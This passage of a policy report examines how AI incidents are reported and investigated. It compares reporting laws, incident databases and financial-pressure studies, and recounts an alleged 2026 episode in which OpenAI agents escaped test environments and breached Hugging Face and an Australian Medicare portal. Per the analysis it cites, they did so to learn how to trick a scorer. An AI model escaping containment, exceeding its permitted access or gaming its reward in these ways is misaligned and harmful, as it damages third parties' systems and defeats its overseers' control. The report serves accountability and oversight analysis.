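An earlier version of the bill seems to have been broader. In July 2025, Senator Scott Wiener's *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure Based on Recommendations* gave major cyberattacks and loss of control of a model as examples of what labs would have to report. By September, legislators had responded to opponents' concerns by limiting some categories to incidents that result in harm. They had also cut the maximum fine from $10 million and made the assessments of internal use confidential, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025).

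Wiener believes that SB 1047, his earlier bill that Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have covered the Hugging Face breach. The bill would have required incidents that increased the risk of critical harm to be reported within 72 hours, even if no one had been hurt. These included a model acting on its own in ways no user had requested. KTVU's *Lawmakers call on AI companies to establish safety pact* (2026) reports that Wiener and legislators from New York and Illinois called on the labs in September 2026 to agree on an industry-wide safety pact. A pact could start sooner than a new law, but a lab could leave it to avoid reporting something embarrassing.

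OpenAI lobbied against SB 53 in 2025 but now wants to strengthen it. In August 2026, it asked California to make labs monitor models during training and testing for behaviour that "could bypass a third party's security controls" and expose that party's private data, according to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*. The word "could" would extend monitoring to near misses, events that might have caused harm but didn't. Monitoring would also help with the 15-day deadline, which starts running only when a lab discovers an incident. However, a duty to monitor would not itself require labs to report what they find, and OpenAI's statement did not propose making the results public.

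Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*, reports a technology executive's concern that smaller rivals would struggle to pay for the extra monitoring, which could help OpenAI keep its lead. OpenAI may therefore have a commercial motive, though it could still be right about the law.

Arnold and Llerena would go further and require labs to report unexpected behaviour, signs of advanced ability in dangerous fields such as biology and hacking, and failures in safety or security, even if no one was harmed. They would also cover unreleased models. To limit the burden, a lab could send a brief notice first and the details once it had dealt with the problem.

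Reason Foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying narrow* defends the existing approach because it focuses on demonstrated risks rather than hypothetical ones. That argument was stronger before the summer of 2026, when agents at three labs got into other organisations' systems. A narrow law still spares labs and officials many trivial reports. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues say one of the early choices California must make is how to sort incoming information about incidents, and they want the state to ensure that it receives enough information about serious ones. One contributor to their report has since joined the emergency office.

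California could sort AI incidents into tiers, as the refineries do. The first tier would cover incidents that injure people or do serious damage, and the second would cover break-ins that do little damage to other organisations. Labs would report the attempts they blocked to the state only as a quarterly count. The state's November recommendations include expanded incident reporting, according to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026).

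### New York and Europe

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, gives developers 72 hours to report critical safety incidents. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* contrasts this single deadline with the California and European deadlines, which vary with severity. Arnold and Llerena point out that New York and Illinois define a critical safety incident exactly as California does. New York will therefore learn of some incidents sooner, but if it interprets the definition as California does, it wouldn't receive a report on a breach like the one at Hugging Face.

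The EU's AI Act defines reportable incidents more broadly than California's law does. Developers of the most capable general-purpose models must report without undue delay any incident that directly or indirectly leads to death or serious harm to someone's health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of laws protecting fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. If a chatbot's advice contributed to one person's death, the developer might have to report it in Europe but not in California, unless the developer had also lost control of the model.

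The EU's voluntary code of practice adds deadlines for the first report:

| Type of incident | Days after the developer becomes aware |
|---|---|
| Serious disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of weights | 5 |
| Death | 10 |
| Other serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment | 15 |

Developers that follow the code also describe the chain of events and analyse the cause, so European officials should get much more than the short statement California requires. The Hugging Face breach might well qualify as a serious cybersecurity breach under the code, although the Act applies to models on the European market and one of the two models involved had not been released. The public gains little from the wider definition, because the Act doesn't require the Commission to publish the reports.

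### Databases built from the news

Outsiders have tried to compile records of AI incidents themselves. The AI Incident Database, which a non-profit runs with volunteers, collects reports of harm from AI and groups those about the same event. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body, runs a monitor that uses software to find AI incidents and hazards in news articles from around the world. Anyone can search both without a lab's permission.

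Incident databases work well for checking whether a certain kind of failure has happened before. They are much less reliable for measuring trends, because an event usually has to reach the press before it is counted. A fake video of a politician may produce hundreds of articles, while a model that tampers with its logs inside a lab gets no coverage unless the lab or an employee reveals it. Totals also rise when a subject becomes fashionable, because reporters write about cases they would have ignored a year earlier.

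The people who run the databases also have to decide what counts as an incident. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) found no agreed definition as of July 2025. Its working definition includes near misses as well as actual harm, as is the practice among safety researchers in other fields. Near misses are the events outsiders most need to know about for an early warning, but the news is least likely to cover them.

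Stanford University's AI Index, a yearly survey of the field, used the AI Incident Database to count 233 incidents in 2024, up 56% from 149 in 2023. A rising count can give the wrong impression if AI use is growing faster. For example, ChatGPT's weekly users rose from 100 million in November 2023 to 300 million in December 2024, so incidents per ChatGPT user fell by almost half. This rate is only an illustration, since many of the incidents had nothing to do with ChatGPT.

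### The missing denominator

The problem is more serious for AI agents, which can act for hours without a person checking each step. Suppose that reported incidents double in a year while the use of agents triples:

| | First year | Second year |
|---|---|---|
| Reported incidents | 100 | 200 |
| Hours of agent use | 10 million | 30 million |
| Incidents per million hours | 10 | 6.7 |

The incident rate has fallen by a third. A newspaper with only the first row could accurately report that incidents had doubled, and its readers would probably conclude that agents had become less safe.

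Outsiders lack the figure in the second row, the amount of work agents do. Refineries record hours worked, airlines report flights and pipeline operators report miles of pipe, but no American law requires an AI lab to publish how long its agents run. Labs sometimes announce how many users they have or how much text their models process, but these figures mix agents with ordinary chatbots and usually leave out the lab's internal use, which is where the Hugging Face breach began.

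Hours may not be the best unit. A faster model can do in ten minutes what took its predecessor an hour, so incidents per hour could rise even if incidents per task stayed the same. Counting tasks also has a weakness, because one task may be to correct a spelling mistake and another to rewrite a company's software. A lab could publish both rates and report them separately for agents that can reach the internet and agents that can't.

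Outsiders would also need to know how much of this activity the lab monitored, because the same published table could result from a falling or a rising incident rate. If the lab in the example caught half of all incidents in the first year and all of them in the second, the true number was 200 in both years and the rate fell by two-thirds. If it caught all of them in the first year and half in the second, the true number rose from 100 to 400 and the rate rose by a third.

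A falling rate is also not enough to reassure the people whom the agents might harm, because the total number of incidents can still rise. Airlines can make each flight safer and still have more crashes if they fly many more flights. In the example, agents caused fewer reported incidents per hour, but the organisations they might break into faced 200 reported incidents instead of 100.

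## Joining accounts to incident counts

Airlines and manufacturers have audited accounts and official incident counts. Researchers can compare the two across many companies to test whether safety tends to get worse after a company comes under financial pressure. If it does, outsiders have a reason to watch a company's finances even when its accounts don't show what it spends on safety.

### Comparing a company with itself

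The usual tool is a regression, which estimates how much one quantity changes, on average, when another does. In its simplest form:

incident rate this year = company's usual rate + b × financial pressure last year + effect of the year + remainder

In symbols, for company i in year t:

y(i,t) = a(i) + b × x(i,t−1) + c(t) + e(i,t)

Here y is the incident rate and x is a measure of financial pressure, such as debt as a share of assets. The term a is the company's normal level, c covers whatever affects every company in a given year, such as a recession, and e is everything else. The researcher wants to know b, which is positive if incident rates tend to rise after pressure increases.

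Financial pressure is measured from the previous year's accounts because accidents cost money. An airline that crashes an aircraft in June will probably report poor profits in December, and a researcher who compared crashes with profits from the same year could conclude that the poor profits led to the crash.

The term a matters because companies differ in ways that have nothing to do with financial pressure. Steelmakers, for example, own heavy machinery, which injures people and also makes good security for loans. Take two invented companies:

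| | Debt as a share of assets | Injuries per 200,000 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Software company, first year | 20% | 1.0 |
| Software company, second year | 30% | 1.1 |
| Steelmaker, first year | 50% | 5.0 |
| Steelmaker, second year | 60% | 5.1 |

Comparing the two companies in the same year shows four more injuries for 30 points more debt, or about 1.3 for every 10 points. Within each company, injuries rise by only 0.1 for every 10 points. The rest of the gap comes from the difference between making steel and writing software. Comparing a company with itself over time removes permanent differences like this one, but not differences that change over time. If a bad new manager harms both the finances and the safety record, the extra injuries will still look like an effect of the finances in the regression.

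### Airlines, factories and profit forecasts

Rose (1990), in *Profitability and Product Quality*, studied 35 large American passenger airlines from 1957 to 1986. Some airlines operated for only part of that period, so she had 726 airline-years. She measured financial health by operating margin, the share of revenue left after operating costs. She counted accidents that killed or seriously injured someone or substantially damaged an aircraft, and adjusted for the number and length of flights.

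When an airline's margin was 7.6 percentage points higher, its accident rate the next year was about 7.4% lower. For a typical airline in the 1980s, that meant 3.17 accidents per million flights instead of 3.42. This first estimate fell just short of statistical significance, but the link became stronger and clearer when Rose compared each airline with itself over time. The main weakness is that she found no clear link for the six largest airlines. She suggested this might be because regulators watch large airlines more closely or because those airlines can raise money more easily.

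In *Financing Constraints and Workplace Safety*, Cohn and Wardlaw (2016) used a much larger sample of 2,251 companies, with 43,721 yearly records from individual workplaces between 2002 and 2009. They matched each workplace's injuries to its parent company's accounts. When a company's debt rose by about 22% of its assets, injuries the following year were 5.6% higher than average. This took the rate from about 4.9 to 5.2 injuries per 200,000 hours worked, the unit OSHA uses. A factory with 100 full-time workers would have one extra injury every three or four years, so a neighbour or investor watching that factory alone would not notice.

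Companies with more cash also had fewer injuries, but this link disappeared when Cohn and Wardlaw compared each workplace with itself. They then looked for events that changed a company's cash for reasons unrelated to safety:

- In 2004, Congress let companies bring foreign profits home at a tax rate of 5.25% instead of 35%. Injury rates fell at companies with foreign profits, relative to similar companies without them.
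- When credit dried up in 2007 and 2008, injury rates rose at companies that had a lot of debt to repay.
- Oil prices climbed from about $25 a barrel in 2002 to more than $130 in 2008. Oil companies had more to spend on their other businesses, and injury rates there fell.

For a company with $1 billion in assets, these results imply that another $146 million in yearly cash flow would cut the injury rate by roughly 8% to 12%. None of the three comparisons is conclusive. The oil test covered only 19 oil companies, and in the credit test the two groups' injury rates were already moving differently before the crisis. Cohn and Wardlaw rely on the agreement among all three, and they caution that the debt result is not strong evidence of cause and effect.

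Investors' expectations can also put financial pressure on a company. *Earnings expectations and employee safety* (Caskey and Ozel, 2017) compared companies that met or narrowly beat analysts' profit forecasts with those that missed them or beat them comfortably. A company that lands just above the forecast may have cut costs to get there. The sample covered 868 companies and 35,350 workplace-years from 2002 to 2011, according to The Pump Handle, a public health blog. Companies that met or narrowly beat forecasts had an injury rate roughly 12% higher than the others, according to the researchers' article *Earnings Expectations and Employee Safety May Not Mix* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2017).

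Among companies whose profits landed just above a forecast, injuries were higher where managers had cut optional spending, which can include training and supervision, and where employees produced more. The link between narrowly beating a forecast and injuries was weaker in heavily unionised industries, in states where injuries cost employers more in insurance, and at companies with many government contracts. That pattern makes sense if managers neglect safety mainly when injuries have few consequences for them. But companies don't land just above a forecast at random. A rush of orders might raise profits above the forecast and also tire workers, leading to more injuries without anyone deciding to cut safety.

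Both of the later studies count everyday injuries, the measure that misled BP. Cohn and Wardlaw mention the Texas City explosion as an example of cost-cutting, but most of the injuries in their data would have been strains, falls and cuts. Their results show that companies short of money neglect the kind of safety that prevents these injuries. Such companies may plausibly neglect process safety too, since its benefits are even slower to appear, but the injury data can't confirm this. The accidents Rose studied are closer to the failures that outsiders fear most. Cohn and Wardlaw left out regulated utilities, so their sample would not have included PG&E.

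### When prosperity is the danger

Later research supports a link between money and safety, but poorer companies are not always more dangerous. *Demand Conditions and Worker Safety* (Charles, Johnson and colleagues, 2022) found that injuries and safety violations at American metal mines increased substantially when metal prices rose. A mine that stops work to repair a conveyor loses more money when its ore is worth more. But when a mine received more cash without a higher price for its output, injuries fell, as Cohn and Wardlaw would predict.

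An outsider who looked only for signs of financial strain would have missed the pressure at Anthropic, which in late 2026 was short of computing power rather than cash.

A second study of airlines also complicates Rose's result. Madsen examined 133 American airlines from 1990 to 2007 and found that they were safest when their finances were either much better or much worse than in the recent past. BYU News' *BYU study finds unexplored link between airlines profitability and their accident rates* reports that each 10% deviation from an airline's profit goal was associated with a 7% lower likelihood of an accident. Rose's straight line can't fit this pattern, but the pattern is consistent with Caskey and Ozel's finding that the danger is greatest close to the target, where a small saving can determine whether a company meets it.

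Lenders and analysts may also affect workplace safety. *Creditor Control Rights and Workplace Safety* (2023) finds that safety suffers when a company breaks the terms of a loan and its creditors press it to cut costs. *Does Analyst Coverage Affect Workplace Safety?* finds that companies followed by more analysts have fewer injuries and more discussion of safety on their earnings calls. Analysts may therefore create pressure through their forecasts but relieve some of it by asking questions.

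The clearest contrary result is Filer and Golbe's 2003 finding that companies with more debt had fewer OSHA violations. Cohn and Wardlaw reply that the study used a small sample and did not compare each company with itself over time. They add that a company can cut safety spending in ways that injure people without breaking a rule.

### The same table for AI labs

Anthropic is the only AI lab with published accounts that cover a lab and little else. Its S-1 gives full-year results for 2023 to 2025, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO filing shows revenue surge, massive losses and $131.7 billion cash* (2026). OpenAI also has audited accounts, but outsiders know about them only from press reports. Financial Express' *OpenAI to delay IPO until 2027?* (2026) cites a New York Times report that the accounts showed a net loss of $38.5 billion for 2025.

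| | Rose's airlines | AI labs in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Companies with suitable accounts | 35 | 1 |
| Full years of accounts | Up to 30 each | 3 |
| Company-years of accounts | 726 | 3 |
| Public official incident count for each company | Yes | No |
| Denominator | Flights | None published |

California has required AI labs to report critical safety incidents only since January 2026, so only one of the three company-years, the one with 2025 accounts, can be matched to incidents in the following year. Even that one is unusable, because the state's summary will not include the labs' names.

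A researcher could follow Cohn and Wardlaw in using the parent company's accounts for Google DeepMind, Meta's lab and xAI. This is reasonable because a parent's budget decisions affect all its businesses. It would raise the number of companies to four at most, and the number of company-years with incident counts for the same year from one to four. But Alphabet's profits come mostly from advertising, and they might stay high while its managers tightened the lab's budget.

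Stock market listings will fill in some of the accounts. Anthropic should publish its 2026 results early in 2027, and OpenAI now expects to list in the first half of that year, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (2026). If OpenAI's filing covers three years, the two labs will have seven company-years of accounts between them:

4 (Anthropic, 2023–2026) + 3 (OpenAI, 2024–2026) = 7

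A stock market listing also brings analysts' earnings forecasts, so outsiders will be able to see whether Anthropic repeatedly beats them by a small margin. But listing does not require a lab to publish its incidents or how many hours its agents ran.

Even if they were filled, five labs would need about 145 years of annual figures to match Rose's 726 company-years. Quarterly figures would cut that to about 36 years, but a company's results in March and June are too similar to count as fully separate evidence.

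The labs are also changing too fast for this method, since comparing a company with itself works best when it does much the same thing each year, as an airline does. Anthropic's operating loss was 772% of its revenue in 2024 and 176% in 2025, so its margin improved by 596 percentage points. Rose's estimate would then predict a 99.7% fall in accidents, which is absurd. Rapid growth could also both drain a lab's cash and leave inexperienced staff in charge of dangerous work, and with so few companies a researcher couldn't tell which of the two had affected safety.

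### Too few catastrophes to count

More accounts would not solve the problem for the worst failures. The airlines in Rose's sample averaged 0.165 fatal accidents each per year, or about 120 in total. Even with that many, she preferred to combine fatal and non-fatal accidents because fatal accidents were too rare for precise estimates.

Suppose that five AI labs publish perfect accounts for 20 years, which makes 100 lab-years, and that half of those are years of financial pressure. Suppose also that pressure doubles a lab's yearly chance of causing a catastrophe from 1% to 2%. The expected number of catastrophes is:

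50 × 1% + 50 × 2% = 1.5

There is a 22% chance that no catastrophe would happen in those 20 years, leaving a researcher nothing to analyse. If exactly one happened, there would be about a one in three chance that it fell in a year without pressure, which would wrongly suggest that pressure made catastrophes less likely. The data therefore couldn't reliably show that pressure had doubled the danger. A count of catastrophes also can't give warning of the first one.

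Near misses would have to stand in for accidents. In the 1980s, American airlines reported 87 incidents, meaning hazards that stopped short of an accident, per million flights, but only three accidents. Because incidents were so much more common, Rose could test whether they were linked to profit margins using just 26 airlines over six years. Among the smallest airlines, each extra percentage point of profit margin was associated with 4% to 8% fewer reported incidents. To match that sample size, five labs would need about 27 years of annual figures, or seven years of quarterly ones.

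However, near misses are easier to hide than accidents. Rose found that international flights had only 1% to 5% as many reported incidents as she would have expected on domestic flights, probably in part because the FAA was less likely to find out about them. At the largest airlines, higher profits went with more reported incidents, and she couldn't tell whether those airlines were less safe or more honest.

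A lab short of money might likewise cut the monitoring that catches near misses. Its reported count could then fall while the true number rose, and the regression would make financial pressure appear to improve safety. So for a lab under pressure, a rise in reported near misses would be stronger evidence about safety than a fall, provided the lab had not improved its monitoring or started running its agents for longer.

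The near misses must also have the same causes as the catastrophe they stand in for. Rose could reasonably assume this of fatal and non-fatal crashes, since an engine failure may kill everyone on board or nobody. For AI labs, an agent escaping a test environment and doing little damage is a better stand-in for a loss of control than a chatbot giving a customer the wrong refund.

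## Accident investigations, subpoenas and lawsuits

A company can usually keep its near misses private until something worse happens and an investigator or a court demands its files. Much of what people now cite as warning signs at BP, Boeing and PG&E became public this way, so all three companies seem more transparent in hindsight than they were at the time.

### Before and after the disaster

| Disaster | Public beforehand | Public only afterwards |
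|---|---|---|
| BP's Texas City refinery, 2005 | Deaths and fires at the site; company-wide savings targets | The refinery's budget cuts; a survey of its workers; its rising number of releases |
| PG&E's Line 132, 2010 | Two requests for money to replace another section | Maintenance budgets; staff warnings; an error in the pipe records |
| Second 737 MAX crash, 2019 | The existence of MCAS; pilots' complaints | The FAA's estimate of future crashes; Boeing staff messages; a survey about pressure |

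Two months before the Texas City explosion, the consultancy Telos gave the refinery's manager the results of a survey of more than 1,000 workers. Telos wrote that it had never seen a site where "the notion 'I could die today' was so real" for so many workers. The public read this two years later in the U.S. Chemical Safety Board's report. Before the explosion, residents could have counted the deaths at the refinery, but they had no way to know how frightened the workers were.

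Outsiders had more information before the second 737 MAX crash, because the first had already exposed MCAS. Boeing described MCAS to airlines 12 days after the Lion Air crash, and newspapers soon reported that pilots were angry that nobody had told them about it earlier. The FAA's estimate of about 15 future fatal accidents dates from 3 December 2018, 97 days before the Ethiopian Airlines crash, but the public didn't see it until a year later. The FAA had told pilots how to respond to the fault and was waiting for Boeing's software fix. If the estimate had been public, passengers could have asked whether those instructions were enough until the fix was ready.

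The House Transportation Committee's final report on the 737 MAX, published in September 2020, drew on about 600,000 pages of records from Boeing, the FAA and others. In a 2016 survey of Boeing employees who did certification work for the FAA, 39% of those who replied reported undue pressure. The committee's Democratic staff wrote the report and Republicans did not endorse it, but it quotes documents that readers can judge for themselves.

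Those documents can also mislead. In 2016, after MCAS behaved unexpectedly in a simulator, Boeing's chief technical pilot for the MAX messaged a colleague that he had unknowingly lied to regulators. Boeing gave the messages to the Justice Department in February 2019, weeks before the second crash, and the public saw them in October. They look damning, but the pilot's lawyers blamed the simulator, and a jury acquitted him of fraud.

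Dominic Gates of The Seattle Times learned from engineers about flaws in Boeing's safety analysis of MCAS. He asked Boeing and the FAA about them shortly before the second crash, but his story appeared a week after it. He needed engineers who were willing to talk to him because no public record contained the analysis.

Even PG&E didn't know some of the evidence, because its records wrongly described the ruptured pipe as seamless. Outsiders with full access to its files in 2009 would have read the same wrong description. In January 2011 the NTSB urged PG&E to find reliable records for its other pipelines, and employees sorted through boxes of paper in an arena near San Francisco.

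The public evidence raised doubts about how these companies were run, but it rarely identified the equipment that would fail. The exception was MCAS, which outsiders learned about only after a crash. People who compare AI labs with older industries should therefore ask what outsiders knew about BP in February 2005, before the investigations began.

### What gives an accident board its force

The NTSB and the CSB can both demand documents and testimony, and they have engineers who know what to ask for. The NTSB published a preliminary report 32 days after the door plug blew out of the Alaska Airlines aircraft in January 2024. The report included a photograph from Boeing's factory that showed the plug in place with bolts missing. But investigators can't obtain records that were never made, and Boeing had no paperwork for the plug's removal.

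Neither board can fine anyone, and federal law bars the use of their conclusions in lawsuits for damages. Witnesses therefore have less reason to withhold information, and the boards can concentrate on causes, including those that didn't involve breaking the law.

Both boards are independent of the regulators whose work they may have to criticise. In 1975, Congress separated the NTSB from the Department of Transportation, which includes the FAA. After San Bruno and Texas City, the boards criticised the regulators as well as the companies.

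The boards can't make anyone follow their advice. On 27 July 2026 the NTSB's chair, Jennifer Homendy, was urging Congress to end a months-long standoff over competing aviation safety measures (Shepardson 2026, *NTSB chair urges Congress to pass aviation safety legislation*). The boards' influence comes mostly from publishing reports that companies, regulators and legislators then have to answer.

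### What OpenAI knew about the Hugging Face breach, and when

No such board investigated after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. OpenAI published its own 37-page report on 26 August. *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) gives many of the dates below. *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (Axios, 2026) reports the June alert, and Metz and Stone of Bloomberg give the date of the first internet access.

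| Date in 2026 | Days since 26 May | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 26 May | 0 | Agents had reached the internet without permission by this date, and an OpenAI team noticed in late May |
| 27 June | 32 | A monitoring tool raised an alert about the agents, but on-call staff let the test continue |
| 11–13 July | 46–48 | The breach reached its height |
| 16 July | 51 | Hugging Face disclosed the breach |
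| 20 July | 55 | OpenAI found evidence that its own agents were responsible |
| 21 July | 56 | OpenAI said so publicly |
| 26 August | 92 | OpenAI's report revealed the signs from May and June |

Staff at OpenAI therefore had a sign of trouble about six weeks before the height of the breach and a specific alert two weeks before it. Outsiders learned of the first sign three months after it appeared, too late to use it as a warning of this attack.

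After the breach, OpenAI didn't yet know what its agents had done. On 17 July it contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the intruder had affected OpenAI's data. It discovered that the intruder was its own software seven days after the breach ended, and told the public a day later. A lab with slow monitoring needs different remedies from one that withholds what it knows, so outsiders need the date of discovery as well as the date of disclosure.

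On 24 July, Reuters reported from unnamed sources that OpenAI had failed to notice the attack for a week. OpenAI confirmed this in a report 33 days later. The Iowa Attorney General's Office (2026) cited the Reuters story in a letter that a group of states sent to OpenAI on 4 August.

OpenAI wrote that, with the benefit of hindsight, some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". The caveat about hindsight is partly fair, because investigators start from a disaster and look back for the signals that preceded it, and they may pay less attention to similar signals that led nowhere. A member of the public who heard in May that an agent had reached the internet could hardly have predicted an attack on Hugging Face, but could reasonably have asked how many other agents had done the same, and whether OpenAI should keep testing hacking skills in an environment that had failed to contain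 an agent.

### An investigation by invitation

METR and Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies how to keep AI systems under control, published a separate 91-page analysis on the same day as OpenAI's report. OpenAI had asked for the analysis and given them about 1,300 agent transcripts, including the models' written reasoning.

This access changed the explanation of the attack. Hugging Face had recovered about 17,600 of the agents' actions from its own side. Its investigators believed the intruder was looking for solutions to the hacking test, as IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face* reports. METR and Redwood could read the agents' reasoning, and concluded that the agents could already produce answers and had attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how to trick the automatic scorer. An accident board without access to a lab's transcripts might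 have settled for the first explanation and recommended the wrong fix.

But OpenAI asked METR and Redwood to look only at 7 to 13 July. The late May discovery and the June alert fell outside that week, so the public must rely mainly on OpenAI's account of how staff handled them. OpenAI also left out the instructions its researchers gave the agents. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, wants the law to require labs to publish what engineers asked for and what the agents did, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*.

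BP's Baker panel had similar strengths and limits. BP appointed it at the CSB's urging and let it study internal documents and survey workers. The panel's remit excluded the cause of the Texas City explosion, but this gap mattered less than the weeks METR and Redwood left out, because the CSB was investigating the cause with its own legal powers. No accident board was examining those weeks, although state attorneys general could demand documents about them.

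Cooperating with investigators may also be risky for staff. Duball reports in *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices* that OpenAI later dismissed three safety employees for allegedly sharing confidential information with outside evaluators, one of whom had been the company's contact with METR and Redwood. OpenAI said the three had mishandled sensitive information and broken its policies.

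OpenAI's report still disclosed more than companies usually do about their own failures. It said that training had sometimes rewarded agents for exploiting weaknesses in their environment, which may have taught them to do it again. No outsider could have discovered this by testing a released model. OpenAI also published the report 44 days after the breach ended, while the CSB took two years to report on Texas City and the NTSB took almost a year to report on San Bruno. A permanent AI board could require the lab to publish an early factual account and then check that account itself.

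### The Medicare portal in Australia

The August reports did not reveal everything. According to California's complaint, OpenAI's models accessed non-public data from Australian government websites in June 2026. One of the sites was a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. In September, around the time a senator proposed a federal AI investigations board, OpenAI confirmed that its agents had got into the portal, according to SC Media's *New bill proposes federal board to investigate AI-driven cyberattacks*.

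That is a delay of two to four months, depending on the exact dates. By comparison, the public learned of an intrusion at Hugging Face three days after it ended, and learned who was responsible eight days after it ended. Hugging Face had noticed the intrusion itself and announced it. When a victim doesn't do that, outsiders may have to wait until the lab searches its own logs and decides to publish what it finds.

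The June access also came before the July breach of Hugging Face. If the public had learned of the access promptly, it would have been a warning sign that OpenAI's agents were getting into other parties' systems. By September, it could show only that the Hugging Face breach had not been the first.

### Subpoenas from the states

A subpoena is a legal order to produce documents or testimony. Attorneys general from 15 states first told OpenAI to preserve its documents. Alabama then issued a subpoena on 24 August under its law against deceptive trade practices (Alabama Attorney General's Office, *Subpoena Duces Tecum #26-0007*, 2026). The Alabama Attorney General's Office (2026) announced an investigation into what it called OpenAI's "complete lack of oversight".

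California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened an investigation in September and served his own subpoena at the start of October. OpenAI said it would provide information about the breach and its response. According to Duball, it had by then also notified 100 outside organisations about misaligned activity, its term for models acting against their instructions. The notices covered cases where models had bypassed an organisation's security, might have disrupted an online service or had otherwise harmed a website or service.

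A subpoena gives officials access that ordinary outsiders lack, but they don't have an accident board's technical staff and don't have to publish what they receive. Consumer law also leads them to focus on deception, such as whether OpenAI's public statements about its testing were true, whereas an accident investigator would spend more time on why on-call staff thought it safe to continue on 27 June.

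### California's suit against OpenAI

On 16 November, Bonta sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group, its business arm, in San Francisco Superior Court. The state's emergency office had already decided that the Hugging Face breach fell below SB 53's reporting threshold. Bonta used two much broader laws, one against unfair competition and one against public nuisances, which are harms to a whole community.

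The most important new information in the complaint is the state's claim that OpenAI told the attorney general's office it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, as reported in NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026). OpenAI had publicly reported 27 such incidents by then, according to IBTimes UK. If both figures are right and count the same kind of event, the public knew about no more than a third of them.

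Bonta called the Hugging Face attack "only one of 80 known incidents", according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. The figure counts losses of control during testing rather than attacks on other companies, and some of these incidents may have harmed nobody. It cannot be compared directly with the 100 notices because one incident may affect several organisations.

The evidence about OpenAI in late 2026 came with very different degrees of support:

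| Claim | Basis |
|---|---|
| Staff noticed unauthorised internet access in late May | OpenAI's own report |
| About 700 agents joined the attack | METR and Redwood's analysis of OpenAI's data |
| OpenAI lost control of agents more than 80 times | The state's account of what OpenAI told it |
| OpenAI misled the public about the safety of its testing | The state's allegation |
| OpenAI put growth ahead of safety | The state's allegation |

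OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, replied that the suit appeared to single the company out over "a challenge that's been identified by every major AI lab". He said OpenAI took misalignment seriously and would keep sharing information with the attorney general. Anthropic and Meta have disclosed break-ins by their own models, which supports his point about other labs. But in the remarks NPR and CBS News quoted, he did not address the gap between 27 and 80.

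The two sides also disagree about how well OpenAI has cooperated. OpenAI describes its effort since July as "extensive and transparent". *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) quotes the state's claim that OpenAI answered its subpoenas with "just a smattering of publicly available information", blog posts and a few dozen redacted messages. Outsiders can't tell who is right without seeing what the state asked for and what it received.

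Another allegation concerns whether OpenAI's repairs worked. The state says that on 20 September an agent escaped its test environment during a training run and reached an outside chatbot. It says OpenAI detected this within minutes, but the run continued for another two hours before human reviewers stepped in. If that is accurate, OpenAI had become much better at noticing escapes since July but was still slow to stop them. If labs published how long they took to detect and stop each incident, outsiders could track both over time.

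No court had ruled on any of the claims when IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* described the case. The state wants a court order to stop the conduct, repayment of any improper gains, and penalties of $2,500 per violation from each defendant. If a court counted 80 incidents as one violation each by both defendants, the penalties would come to:

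80 × 2 × $2,500 = $400,000

A court could count the violations differently, for example by treating each misleading statement as a separate violation. Even so, an order that changed how OpenAI tests its models would probably matter more than the penalties.

The case may be most useful to outsiders for the documents it produces. Each side can demand evidence from the other before trial, and some of it may appear in public filings. Eva Rowe, who lost both parents at Texas City, settled her suit against BP in 2006 on the condition that the company release internal documents. Most settlements have no such condition. If California and OpenAI settle early or the judge seals the evidence, the public may never learn what happened in the other incidents.

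### The federal inquiry

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces federal consumer protection law, is also investigating OpenAI and other AI developers. The inquiry became public at the end of September. The FTC can compel companies to hand over documents and answer written questions, but it normally keeps an investigation confidential unless it brings a case or reaches a settlement.

The public knows that Anthropic received an FTC demand because the company disclosed it in its S-1. OpenAI, which is still private, has no such public filing. A demand shows that the FTC had questions, but it doesn't mean that the agency had found wrongdoing.

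### Bills for an AI accident board

The United States had no permanent accident board for AI in December 2026, but members of Congress had proposed two. In September, Senator Edward Markey introduced a bill for an independent board of five members, appointed by the president and confirmed by the Senate. The board could issue subpoenas and would have to publish its findings, according to ExecutiveGov's *Cybersecurity Bill Seeks Independent Cyber Incident Probe*. It would also examine near misses and failures by regulators, and run a voluntary system for reporting near misses anonymously.

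On 18 November, Representatives Morgan Luttrell and Ritchie Torres introduced the ROOT CAUSE Act, which would create a board to review major cyber incidents within the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps protect computer networks. Infosecurity Magazine's *US Lawmakers Propose CISA Board to Review Major Cyber Incidents* reports that the board would need a majority vote to open an investigation and could not assign legal blame. The board would be in an awkward position if CISA itself had responded poorly to an attack, much as the NTSB was when it shared a department with the FAA.

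The Cyber Safety Review Board, which the Department of Homeland Security set up in 2022, illustrates the risk. It severely criticized Microsoft's security in a 2024 report, but it had no subpoena power and depended on companies to cooperate. In January 2025 the department dismissed all its members while they were investigating Chinese intrusions into American telephone companies.

Markey's board would be more like the NTSB, but it would concentrate on federal systems and critical infrastructure such as power grids. The Hugging Face breach might qualify only as a near miss, because Hugging Face runs neither. Both bills also focus on cyber incidents, so a model that helped someone make a biological weapon would probably fall outside them unless it had also attacked a computer system.

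## Researcher departures and public statements by staff

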